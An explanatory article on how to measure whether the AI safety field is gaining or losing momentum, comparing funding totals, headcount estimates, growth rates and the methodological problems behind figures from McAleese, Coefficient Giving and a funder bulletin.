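# Measuring whether the AI safety field is gaining or losing momentum

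## What it means for a field to gain or lose momentum

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Much of it is technical. Some researchers study what happens inside a trained model as it produces an answer (interpretability), some test whether a model could carry out dangerous tasks (evaluations), and others look for training methods that make a system act as its developers intend (alignment). Other people write policy proposals, advise governments or campaign for regulation. People in the field work at AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, at non-profits such as METR, which evaluates new models, at universities, and at government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

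The boundaries of the AI safety field are vague. Texas Public Radio's September 2026 guide, *The AI safety debate is confusing*, groups researchers and campaigners together as "safetyists". It lists the effective altruists who fund such work as a separate faction. AI ethicists, who worry about harm that AI already does, such as biased hiring software, are another. A different writer could reasonably count all of these people as part of the field, or only the safetyists.

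Observers disagree about whether the field as a whole is growing or fading. In a May 2024 Bloomberg column, excerpted on Marginal Revolution as *The death of the AI safety movement?*, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that the movement peaked in March 2023, when many prominent people signed a petition for a six-month pause in AI development. In autumn 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz described in his newsletter, thezvi, members of Congress stopping in one after another at a safety advocate's meeting in Washington to ask how much time was left. He also relayed a pollster's finding that the importance voters attach to AI had risen as much in one week as in the previous year.

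Opinion may have turned in the two years between them, but the two men also used different evidence. Cowen cited a failed petition, a Senate document that favoured AI development and a run of product launches. Mowshowitz cited resignations, hearings and polls. Neither man cited how many people do safety research, what they produce or who pays them.

### The research field and the movement

Cowen's column clears up part of the puzzle by distinguishing safety work from the movement around it. He expected the work to continue "under many guises", in companies and in government, and thought that only the "intellectual movement" had peaked. The AI safety field, broadly defined, includes everyone whose work aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. The AI safety movement is the part of that effort that tries to change what governments, companies and the public do, rather than the part that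 does research.

Research and campaigning can move in opposite directions, even though they share people. The president of METR and the chief executive of Apollo Research, another organisation that tests models, both testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI agents in autumn 2026. According to Cowen, the call for a pause "got nowhere" after March 2023, but research organisations kept hiring. McAleese estimated in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) that more people worked on technical safety in 2025 than in 2022.

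Some people inside the field regarded the pause campaign as an error. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, a researcher interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked what mistakes their community had made. Common answers included advocating an unhelpful pause and ignoring policy for too long. The researcher chose the experts partly for convenience and could not get anyone from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a historically influential safety organisation. So although the interviews are good evidence that this disagreement existed, they are not a reliable guide to how common either view was.

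In the opposite case, the movement grows while the research field shrinks. Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, according to Texas Public Radio. Mowshowitz reads his departure as a tipping point in public and political attention. If ten safety researchers had also quit to campaign, their departures would have shrunk the field and strengthened the movement, so a headcount taken that month would have shown a loss of momentum while a poll showed a gain.

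Sociologists have further divided the political side into beliefs and organisations. *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements* (McCarthy and Zald, 1977) defines a "social movement" more narrowly than everyday usage does, as a set of opinions and beliefs in a population that favour some change in society. The organisations pursuing the same broad change make up a "social movement industry". In the paper's example, the American civil rights movement was the large part of the population that wanted "justice for black Americans", and the industry was the NAACP, the Congress of Racial Equality and other groups pursuing that goal. The paper also separates "adherents", who believe in the goal, from "constituents", who give time or money to an organisation. An opinion poll on AI counts adherents, while a list of donors or staff counts constituents, and either number can change without the other.

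### Five meanings of momentum

In physics "momentum" has an exact definition. Applied to a field of work, the word can refer to the field's size, its growth, the acceleration of that growth, its share of something larger, or its influence. An invented example shows how far these can diverge. (The first year's staff is a rounded figure.)

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 56 | 100 | 150 |
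| Growth in safety staff | – | 80% | 50% |
| Safety staff added | – | 44 | 50 |
| All AI staff | – | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Safety share of all AI staff | – | 1% | 0.75% |

Size is a count, which rose from 100 to 150 in the last year. Growth is the change in that count over a period, in this case 50%.

Acceleration is the change in growth, and its direction can depend on the unit. In the example, the field's percentage growth fell from 80% to 50%, but the number of people it added rose slightly, from 44 in the second year to 50 in the third. Percentage growth tends to fall as a small field gets bigger, because each percentage point takes more people: 80% of 56 is about 45 people, while 80% of 10,000 is 8,000. Anyone who reports a slowdown should therefore say whether they mean percentage growth or the number of people added.

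Share is the size of the safety field divided by the size of the larger thing, which is the denominator. It follows a simple rule:

new share = old share × (1 + growth of safety staff) ÷ (1 + growth of all AI staff)

With the figures above, that is 1% × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75%. The share falls whenever the larger group grows faster than the smaller one. The safety field would have needed 200 people in the third year to keep its 1% share. McCarthy and Zald similarly observed that as a society's resources grow, the amount that reaches movements can rise even if their share does not.

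How much a falling share matters depends on how the work scales. If the number of safety workers grows from 100 to 150 while the AI industry grows from 10,000 to 20,000 people, safety's share of the workforce falls from 1% to 0.75%. The 150 may serve the larger industry as well as the 100 served the smaller one if one good technique protects every model, but coverage is thinner if every new product needs its own testers.

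Influence is the difference the field makes to decisions, such as whether a company delays a release because of a test result or a legislature passes a bill it would otherwise have dropped. The table doesn't measure influence, and headcount is a poor substitute because the 50 new people may have changed nothing, or just two of them may have changed a great deal. A newspaper could also use this table to report truthfully that safety staff grew by half, that their growth is slowing, that the field added more people than in the previous year, and that safety's share of the industry fell by a quarter.

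### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

The quantities in the table are all resources. The standard terms for tracing resources to results come from the evaluation of aid projects, in particular from the *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024), published by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. Inputs are the money, people, equipment and institutions that go into an effort. Outputs are the products and services that come out of it. Outcomes are the short-term and medium-term effects of the outputs, and impacts are the higher-level and longer-term effects.

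In AI safety, for example, a foundation might pay five researchers (input), who publish a method for detecting when a model conceals its intentions (output). A company then adopts the method and holds back a model that fails the test (outcome), which prevents some harm (impact). Impact is the hardest of these to observe because the harm never happened.

Outputs are tempting evidence because, as a note in the OECD glossary explains, the team doing the work controls them and evaluators can attribute them to that team. Outcomes also depend on other people. The company in the example might have held the model back for commercial reasons. In working definitions from 2000, the OECD called an agency efficient if it turns inputs into outputs well, and effective if its outputs lead to outcomes. A field can therefore be very efficient without being effective.

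Whether money can stand in for everything further along the chain is similar to a question sociologists have argued about since the 1970s. The dominant theories had explained movements by grievance, with more discontent leading to more protest. McCarthy and Zald cited several studies that found little or no such relationship, and they proposed resource mobilisation theory, which starts from resources instead. Groups need money, labour, facilities and legitimacy before they can act, and someone has to gather these. They were willing to assume that any society has enough discontent to supply a movement, provided that the movement is effectively organised and has the backing of some established elite.

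McCarthy and Zald did not treat resources as a measure of activity, still less of success. They wrote that the amount of activity is "crudely a function of the resources" an organisation controls, because similar organisations vary tremendously in how efficiently they turn resources into action. Authorities can then frustrate what the organisation does. Notes for *Soc 924*, a sociology course at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, describe some of the paper's many hypotheses as "clearly wrong" and others as "quite useful". McCarthy and Zald also warned that they relied heavily on American cases and on organisations of the left. For AI safety, the cautious inference is that a rise in funding shows the field could do more, but is weaker evidence that it does more, and weaker still that anyone acts on the results.

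*A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005) applies ideas from the study of social movements to groups of scholars who try to change the direction of a discipline. *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014) summarises the theory's four propositions. Such a group is more likely to emerge when high-status people object to where their discipline is heading. It is more likely to succeed if it can obtain funding and jobs, if it has places to meet potential recruits, and if it frames its ideas to address the concerns of people already in the discipline. AI safety fits the first proposition rather well, because Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to found modern deep learning, has become one of the best-known people to warn about it. But Frickel and Gross drew the propositions from selected cases and offered them as a starting point, so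 they are more useful as a list of things to look for than as a forecast.

In the interview with Muehlhauser, Frickel gave climate science as an example of a field where research output and policy outcomes diverged. Climate scientists had produced "more and better data" and refined their theories, while an organised movement of deniers blocked meaningful policy in the United States. A count of climate papers over that period would have accurately shown a thriving field, but it would not have indicated what was happening to emissions policy.

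### Stocks, flows and timing

A stock is an amount at one moment, such as the number of people employed on 1 January or the money in a foundation's account. A flow is an amount over a period, such as the number of people who joined during the year or the grants the foundation paid out. The stock at the end of a year equals the stock at the start plus what came in, minus what went out.

The 50 extra staff in the invented example are a net figure. It could mean that 60 people joined and 10 left, or that 90 joined and 40 left. In the second case, a reporter who followed only departures would have seen 40 resignations in a year when the field grew by half. A flow can also shrink while the stock keeps rising. If recruitment fell from 90 to 60 the next year and another 40 people left, the field would still grow by 20 people.

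A leading indicator moves before the quantity it stands for, and a lagging indicator moves after it. Whether an indicator leads or lags depends on what it is compared with. Grants awarded this year may lead next year's headcount, while headcount leads papers because research takes time to do and publish. A year of record publications can therefore reflect hiring decisions made much earlier, and it may coincide with a fall in new grants.

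McCarthy and Zald describe how pensioners organised to lobby for Medicare, the American health insurance programme for the elderly, after the bill was already before Congress, the reverse of the order most people would expect. The American Medical Association had claimed that old people were not complaining about their medical care, and a lobbying group created by the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation, then brought pensioners together. An observer waiting for pensioners' groups to form as an early sign of legislation would have seen them only after the bill had reached Congress.

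A peak is also difficult to recognise. Frickel described studies in which researchers coded decades of newspaper reports of strikes, boycotts and marches and found that national protests come in waves, with relatively calm periods between them. If campaigning about AI follows the same pattern, which nobody knows yet, a decline after a burst of activity could be a lull between waves or the end of the movement, and the two would look much alike for the first year or two.

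### Tests for an indicator

According to the OECD's glossary, an indicator is "always approximate only" and needs interpretation even when measured accurately. Indicators still vary widely in quality, depending mostly on whether they have a stated boundary, a constant method, a suitable denominator and a known link to what they represent.

The boundary is the rule for what goes into the count. McCarthy and Zald compared the difficulty to one that economists face, who may define a furniture industry, a sitting-furniture industry or a chair industry. A group that wants to liberalise abortion law could, in the same way, belong to the women's movement or to the population control movement. McAleese's count of AI safety organisations takes in those that he could find and judged to be focused on, or making a significant contribution to, safety research or non-technical work such as governance and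 advocacy. One commenter replied that dozens of organisations were missing. With a stated rule and a published list, an objection of that kind leads to a correction. Without them, two people can disagree indefinitely about whether the field has 500 members or 5,000. (Counts of papers have the same problem in the choice of search terms.)

The method has to stay the same from year to year, or a change in method will look like a change in the field. McAleese's earlier count assumed that each organisation began with one person and grew linearly to its current staff. His later count covered more organisations and gave each one its current staff for every year since its founding. These changes raised his estimate of the number of technical safety researchers in 2016 from under 50 to over 100. Comparing the 2016 figure from the old series with the 2025 figure from the new one would therefore exaggerate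 the growth. Used alone, the new series overstates the early years, as McAleese acknowledged for 2015, and so tends to understate how fast existing organisations grew.

Changes in small numbers are hard to interpret even when the method of measurement stays the same. A team of five that loses two people has shrunk by 40%, which may mean very little. *III. Performance Measures*, an archived US government page on assessing science programmes, suggests a rolling three-year average to address this problem in patent counts, which tend to be low in basic research. Averaging steadies the series, but a real change in direction then takes longer to show.

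The right denominator depends on the question. In the invented industry, which grew from 10,000 people to 20,000, most of the newcomers might have been sales and support staff, with the number of researchers rising only from 2,000 to 2,500. Safety's share of all staff would still have fallen from 1% to 0.75%, but if all the safety staff are researchers, its share of research staff would have risen from 5% to 6%. The share of all staff is the right measure of how the industry divides its payroll, while the share of research staff is the right measure of what its researchers work on.

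The weakest point of an indicator is usually its link to the thing it stands for. *Vital signs for basic research in the behavioral and social sciences*, in the journal *Scientometrics*, suggests that employment of scientific personnel may indicate growth or decline of activity in a field, and that citations give estimates of quality comparable to the judgments of other scientists. Neither indicator measures practical effect. Martin and Irvine, who tried to compare radio astronomy groups in *Assessing Basic Research*, concluded that there is no simple measure of a scientist's contribution to knowledge. AI safety adds a further difficulty, because some of its work has to persuade legislators. An indicator can also become less reliable once people know that others are watching it. If journalists judge AI companies by the size of their safety teams, a company can move its product-reliability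 engineers into the safety team and raise its headcount without doing any new safety research.

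## Funding

Nobody publishes an official total for spending on AI safety. Analysts estimate it from grant databases, funders' statements, government budgets and guesses about what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. The estimate depends heavily on which of these sources they use and what they count as safety.

### How analysts build a total

Grant databases are the easiest source to check. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists the recipient, topic, award date and amount of each grant. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, supplies most of the money for Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), the largest funder of AI safety. Grant databases omit grants that funders keep private, and they show when the money was awarded rather than when it arrived.

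Annual funding totals depend on whether they count commitments, which are money promised to grantees, or disbursements, which are money paid out. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Counted as commitments, these grants add about $138 million to a single year. Spread evenly over their terms, they add about $58 million in each of the first two years. Commitment totals will therefore rise sharply in a year when a funder signs many long grants, and may fall the next year even if the grantees spend at a steady rate.

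Funders' own statements can include private grants, but each funder decides what to count and outsiders can't check the total. Figures from funders and recipients also overlap. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, obtained commitments for that amount during 2025 from supporters including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Adding FAR.AI's figure to those funders' totals would count the same money twice. Public funding figures can also include private money. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a survey that McAleese last updated in January 2025, describes a $20 million US National Science Foundation programme that included $5 million from Open Philanthropy.

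Government announcements are hard to turn into annual figures. In April 2023 the UK promised £100 million for the taskforce that later became the AI Security Institute. One reader of McAleese's survey couldn't tell how many years the money was for, and entered $20 million for 2024 as a guess. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes a draft US bill that would fund and strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, but he doubts that it was ever likely to pass. Money in a draft bill isn't yet committed, so it shouldn't be included in a total.

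Companies mostly do not disclose what they spend on safety. McAleese estimated it by multiplying the size of each safety team by the average salary, then doubling the result to cover taxes, benefits, offices and computing. The doubling is a rule of thumb. Total expenses were 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 3.3 times at Redwood. For OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Conjecture together, he estimated about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. He thought this was probably too low even then, because companies can spend far more on computing than non-profits can. The estimate is also badly out of date, since he assumed that Anthropic had 164 employees.

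Investment in safety-minded companies should be counted separately from grants, because investors expect a return and their money pays for products as well as safety research. By the time of McAleese's survey, investors had put $25 million into Conjecture, a start-up with a safety team, and over $7 billion into Anthropic. If the investment in Anthropic were counted as safety funding, it would far exceed the $111 million that McAleese found from all grantmakers in 2024.

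### The figures since 2017

The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated total spending on AI safety in 2017 at about $9 million. McAleese's estimate of $111 million for 2024 is about twelve times as much, equivalent to 43% growth a year. The two estimates used different methods, so that rate is only a rough guide, but the difference in methods could not plausibly be hiding a decline.

Coefficient Giving's own figures are more recent and show faster growth. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it reports that it is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its commitments grew by 109% in 2025 and, if this forecast holds, will grow by at least 185% in 2026, which would mean growth is speeding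 up in both percentage and dollar terms.

Forecasts of this kind are unreliable in both directions. In March 2026, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) warned that its AI giving might not "increase dramatically" that year, because some staff would spend their time creating new organisations, which takes more work per dollar. Its AI giving did increase dramatically. For 2024, the reader who tabulated McAleese's survey projected $80 million from Open Philanthropy and $189 million in total, well above what McAleese later counted.

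The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, covers eleven funders. These are its largest:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1B | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | 2 |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M | 8 |
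| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20M | 2 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | 2 |

Adding two smaller funders with figures for both years brings the totals to $541 million for 2025 and about $1.78 billion for 2026. These totals include some money twice because funders give to each other.

Several of the 2026 figures are less reliable than they appear. The running total on the website of Longview, which advises wealthy donors, rose from $89 million to $266 million in the first half of the year, and the bulletin doubles the difference to estimate the full year. One very large gift in the spring would make that estimate far too high. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had announced $130 million in grants, and the bulletin's full-year figure of $250 million is a guess. The foundation's "AI resilience" programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects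 on young people, as well as model safety. McAleese's definition, which covers only research on risks from advanced AI, would exclude some of that.

### Why the totals for 2024 disagree

Coefficient Giving reports spending $168 million on AI safety in 2024, but some accounts put the figure near $64 million. The lower figure comes from a table that McAleese posted in the comments under his survey after going through that year's grant data. The table lists $63.6 million for Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving's former name, which leaves a gap of about $104 million to explain.

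Much of the gap comes from a difference in scope. The chief executive's letter gives a figure of $46 million for technical AI safety alone in 2024. If the two statements rest on the same accounts, the other $122 million went to security and fieldbuilding. McAleese's figure is higher than $46 million, so he must have included some of this other work, but he left out most of it. Open Philanthropy's grant categories made such work easy to miss. In May 2024 it awarded $2.4 million to MATS, one of the main programmes that train AI safety researchers. Its *AI Safety Support* page lists the grant under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", so a search of its separate category for risks from advanced AI alone would have missed it.

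Unpublished grants explain some of the rest. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) reports that about 15% of the money Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024 came from donors other than Good Ventures, and that its public database generally left that money out. If the same proportion applied to AI, and the $168 million includes such money, unpublished grants would come to about $25 million, or a quarter of the gap. Differences in scope and any grants added to the database after McAleese looked would account for most of the remaining $79 million.

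That split is approximate, because the 15% is an average across every cause that Open Philanthropy supported, including a fund against lead poisoning that had raised $104 million. Outside donors may have given much less than 15% of the AI money, or more. Scope is very probably the larger cause of the gap, because unpublished grants could explain over half of it only if outside donors had supplied more than 31% of the AI total, about twice the average.

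For 2025, the discrepancy is reversed. The bulletin's tally of public grants attributes $400 million to Coefficient, more than the $351 million Coefficient itself reports. The bulletin adds up two whole funds, one of them for global catastrophic risks in general, and its total may include AI policy grants, which Coefficient doesn't mention when describing its own figure.

| What the figure covers | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
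|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient: technical AI safety only | $46M | $157M | 3.4 times |
| Coefficient: technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168M | $351M | 2.1 times |
| Outside tallies of public grants (McAleese, then the bulletin) | $63.6M | $400M | 6.3 times |

All three rows describe the same funder in the same two years. Only the first two use the same method for both years, and they differ because technical research grew faster than the rest of the portfolio. The sixfold rise in the last row mostly reflects a change of method, so citing it as evidence that AI safety is booming would be misleading even though the figures are accurate.

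### Safety grants and capital spending

AI safety funding may be growing quickly and still be falling behind the industry whose risks it is meant to reduce. A common way to check is to compare it with the industry's capital spending, which is what companies pay for long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

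Coefficient committed about 86 cents for every $1,000 of this spending in 2025. In 2026 it would commit about $1.38, a rise of 61%. To keep the 2025 ratio, it would need to commit only about $620 million in 2026, well below its forecast. However, the four companies' spending is due to rise by $315 billion and Coefficient's commitments by about $650 million, or roughly $1 for every $485.

Whether the ratio rose or fell also depends on how long the grants last. If the 2026 grants cover two years on average and the 2025 grants covered one, the 2026 commitments would supply about $500 million a year, or 69 cents for every $1,000 of capital spending, and safety's share would have fallen. Coefficient has published the terms of only some of its recent grants, so outsiders can't rule this out. Capital spending doesn't have this problem because it is what the companies spend in the year.

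The ratio is also crude for other reasons. The numerator covers only one funder's giving and leaves out company safety teams and governments. The denominator includes Amazon's warehouses and data centres unrelated to frontier AI, but omits AI researchers' salaries and most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending. Both 2026 figures are forecasts, and Amazon later raised its planned spending to about $220 billion (*Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*, Fortune, July 2026).

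Nobody has shown that safety research ought to grow in step with construction. The ratio shows that philanthropic safety work is tiny compared with investment in AI. A better measure of a change in priorities would be the share of research staff or computing that each company gives to safety, but the companies mostly don't disclose this.

### The FTX Future Fund

A funding total can be a poor forecast of later funding. For example, the Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened in February 2022. McAleese estimates that the fund gave about $32 million to AI safety projects by August, and that Open Philanthropy spent $46 million on AI safety in all of 2023. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and the fund closed.

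Recipients had to return many of the donations made after 11 August 2022, so McAleese stopped his count at the start of that month. An observer who added up grants that summer would have correctly reported a large new funder, but the total would not have shown that all of the funder's money depended on how well one company did. A project that hired people on the basis of a grant could have had staff and no income by the winter.

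FTX's collapse also distorts funding trends. An analyst who includes the Future Fund and starts the series in 2022 will find slower growth afterwards than one who leaves it out. The collapse is good evidence that funding can disappear quickly, but it is poor evidence that a field ends when this happens, because the AI safety field outlasted the fund and, by McAleese's count, grew afterwards.

### Dependence on a few donors

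According to the bulletin's figures, Coefficient Giving supplied about 74% of the funding in 2025 and will supply about 56% in 2026. The field would depend on it less mainly because of funding from the OpenAI Foundation and Longview's donors. Coefficient is also drawing on more donors. Across all its causes, it directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, more than double the previous year's amount.

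The field has fewer independent sources of money than a list of funders suggests. Jaan Tallinn, a technology investor, funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund and is one of the first backers of Lightcone Commons, alongside Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals, got about 40% of its money from Open Philanthropy in 2022. If Moskovitz changed his mind about AI safety, the amounts in several rows of the table would fall at the same time.

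Some groups can also lose funding while the total rises, because a donor changes direction. Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, wrote in early 2025 that Good Ventures supplied over half of philanthropic AI safety funding, and that many organisations relied on it for about 80% of their budgets. Although total funding was growing rapidly, Good Ventures had recently stopped supporting several kinds of work, including many think tanks outside the United States and research on whether digital minds could be sentient.

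Concentration also makes growth in funding less informative. About half of the bulletin's projected rise between 2025 and 2026 comes from Coefficient alone. However large the sum, one organisation's decision to spend faster reflects a single judgement that the work is worth paying for, whereas ten unconnected foundations each deciding to double their spending would reflect ten separate judgements.

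### Money waiting for grantmakers

Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main constraint on scaling up. Grantmakers have to find projects, check the people behind them and decide how much to give. A Coefficient grantmaker estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this for AI safety. In late 2025, Coefficient's technical team had three grant investigators for over $140 million in grants a year. The bulletin's figures for 2026 work out to about $14 million per person for Coefficient's 70 AI safety staff and $125 million per person for the OpenAI Foundation's two.

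A funder's commitments can jump when it simplifies its approvals, even if its wealth and the quality of the projects stay the same. At Coefficient, a typical grant now needs active agreement from only one person besides the main investigator. It approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. He is setting up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Part of the growth between 2025 and 2026 probably comes from such changes, though Coefficient regards the higher totals as a sign that it is finding more good opportunities. Its staff have reported that impact per dollar stayed about the same as technical grants more than tripled, but they were assessing the funder's own choices.

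Critics doubt that the shortage of grantmakers is as severe as it sounds. They point out that established groups such as METR and Apollo Research could readily use another $10 million each, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes millions through evaluators hired for a month or two. Coefficient's staff have replied that some groups are looking for other donors, that further money might achieve too little to meet Coefficient's standard, and that some requests are waiting in a queue. Only the queue clearly reflects a shortage of grantmakers. Unspent money may equally mean that a funder is selective, and total spending isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

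### Money from AI companies and their staff

A much larger source of money may be coming. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and at the company's February 2026 valuation those pledges were worth about $37.8 billion. The pledges aren't legally binding, and the shares are hard to turn into cash until the company lists on a stock exchange or finds private buyers. Other employees have also pledged shares.

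*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) models how much money from the Anthropic founders' shares and the OpenAI Foundation's stake might reach the AI safety field. It starts with the value of these holdings and estimates how much the owners could turn into cash, how much of that they would give away each year, and how much of the giving would go to AI safety. In the central scenario, annual funding rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, then stays roughly level until 2035. The field could use only $0.92 billion of the 2028 money responsibly. About $20 billion in unspent money would accumulate by 2032, and the field couldn't absorb a full year's funding until 2033.

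Chuzeville presents this as a scenario, and its starting point is doubtful. The model puts all AI safety funding in 2025 at $0.22 billion, less than Coefficient alone committed that year. Its figure for 2027 is less than half of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. Chuzeville uses a strict definition of AI safety, which may explain part of the difference. But if funders commit about $1.78 billion in 2026, as forecast in the bulletin, the jump in 2028 would be about fourfold instead of nearly seventeenfold. Funders would also be committing almost twice as much in 2026 as Chuzeville assumes the field can use well two years later. Either the model underestimates the field's capacity or some of the current money will be slow to do any good.

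People who welcome this wealth see it as a sign of strength. Many of the likely donors understand the technology and already worry about it, so recipients wouldn't have to persuade them that the problem exists. Coefficient says it is spending quickly now partly because organisations need time to grow before new donors arrive. Leicht thinks the money could also improve American AI policy by helping politicians from both parties develop serious positions on safety.

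The same money can also be seen as a form of dependence, because the donors' wealth rises with the value of the companies that safety advocates may want to restrain. Critics expect the donors to favour technical research within the industry over campaigns to slow it down, and some fear this will lead to safetywashing, in which companies present ordinary product work as safety work. In Chuzeville's model, nearly all of the money comes from two AI companies whose owners gain access to it in 2028, so a fall in AI share prices could shrink both sources at once. A grantee that depended on these shares would face a risk similar to the one FTX's grantees faced, although FTX, unlike these companies, was a fraudulent business.

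Leicht accepts that the money could do a lot of good but worries about where it will go. Washington has only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups, which he thinks share a narrow set of tactics. New donors might overfund those few and provoke a political backlash, or hold back because no group represents their views. He wants the new donors to build a wider range of organisations first. He admits to a bias, since he liked the draft bill that some of the main groups opposed.

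Grant records could eventually show whether donations from AI company staff make the safety field dependent on those companies. That will be hard to argue if the staff fund independent auditors, critics of their employers and campaigns for binding rules. If nearly all of their money goes to research that the companies would have wanted anyway, total funding could reach a record high while the field has less freedom to oppose them.

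## Numbers of people and organisations

McAleese's September 2025 count is still the most detailed public estimate of how many people work on AI safety. He estimated that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs), up from about 400 in his first count in 2022. Two people who each spend half their working week on safety count as one FTE.

| | 2022 | 2025 | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
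| Technical research | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Other work, such as governance and advocacy | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

McAleese also fitted curves to yearly estimates going back to 2010. On those curves, technical FTEs grow by 21% a year and technical organisations by 24%. The same work also includes a 40% figure, so people could quote it selectively to make growth look faster or slower.

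### How McAleese counted

He first listed organisations using Gemini Deep Research, Google's AI research tool, and data from Ryan Kidd of MATS, the training programme. The list had 70 technical organisations, a few of which had closed, and 45 non-technical ones.

He then estimated the FTEs at each organisation from its staff page, LinkedIn and its published work. He described the final number as an intuitive guess. Where an institute also worked on other subjects, he guessed what fraction of its staff worked on AI safety.

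He estimated yearly totals from the list by projecting each organisation's current staff back to its founding. He then fitted an exponential curve, which represents growth by a constant percentage each year, to those totals.

The 21% growth rate reflects only the founding of new organisations, because the reconstruction assumes that each organisation's staff count never grows. If every safety group had doubled its staff in 2025, the estimated total for every year back to 2010 would have doubled, and the growth rate would have stayed the same.

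### Why the growth rates differ

Most of the gap between 21% and 40% comes from the non-technical list. The 21% covers technical work only, for which the headline totals imply a fairly similar 26%. The non-technical total rose fivefold, partly because McAleese included more kinds of organisation the second time. Sorting his 2025 list by founding date shows how much this mattered:

| Non-technical organisations | FTEs in the 2022 count | FTEs in the 2025 count |
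|---|---|---|
| 12 that he named in both counts | 76 | 166 |
| 13 that existed by 2022 but joined the list later | – | 128 |
| 20 that began in 2023 or later | – | 195 |

The 2022 count also had 10 FTEs under "other". About a quarter of the 2025 total was at organisations that McAleese could have included in the 2022 count. Leaving these organisations out lowers the whole field's growth from 40% to about 34% a year. Assuming instead that they already had their 2025 staff in 2022 lowers it to about 28%.

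The technical totals aren't quite comparable either. The 2022 count included 80 people outside the listed organisations, such as independent researchers and trainees, whom McAleese found through their posts on a research forum. The 2025 count has no such category, which makes growth look slower, but it also covers many more small groups, which has the opposite effect.

The reconstructed history also starts higher, with about 400 FTEs at technical organisations that existed by 2022, compared with 300 in the original count. Measured from 400, technical FTEs grew by only about 15% a year between 2022 and 2025.

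The 2022 count was very uncertain. McAleese gave a range of 140 to 761 people, and growth from 761 to 1,100 in 2025 would be 13% a year. The range is probably too wide, because he added up the lowest figure for every organisation and then the highest, and he is unlikely to have erred in the same direction every time. He gave no range for 2025. Every version of the calculation shows growth, and 30 of the technical organisations on his list began after 2022, so it is fairly certain that the field grew. The rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 40% a year.

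### Errors in the list

Readers who worked at the listed organisations disputed several of the figures. McAleese estimated that the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, had 10 FTEs. Someone there estimated 18 and called McAleese's figure a major undercount. McAleese had estimated 25 in 2022, so anyone comparing his two tables would conclude that the centre had lost 60% of its researchers.

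McAleese listed 25 full-time-equivalent staff at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, in 2025, up from 4 in 2022. Most of this sixfold rise probably comes from a looser definition of AI safety work. A member of staff thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant to AI safety, because it also covers AI ethics and the humanities.

Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, also appears twice in McAleese's count, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. He confirmed that this was an error, and another version of the count has 604 active technical FTEs instead of 620. His non-technical list includes OpenAI and Google DeepMind but leaves out Anthropic's policy staff. One reader pointed out that the technical list was missing many Chinese groups, including some that describe their work as AI safety. The list includes a group at Peking University,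 but a search that starts from English-language websites will tend to miss others.

The most serious objection to McAleese's total came from the reader from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, who argued that it counts people at AI safety organisations, while many people do safety research elsewhere. A university researcher may work only on safety but never use the label. McAleese agreed, and added that the total also misses people who divide their time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods. The total does include some staff at safety organisations who don't work on safety, but the reader expected the missing people to outnumber them.

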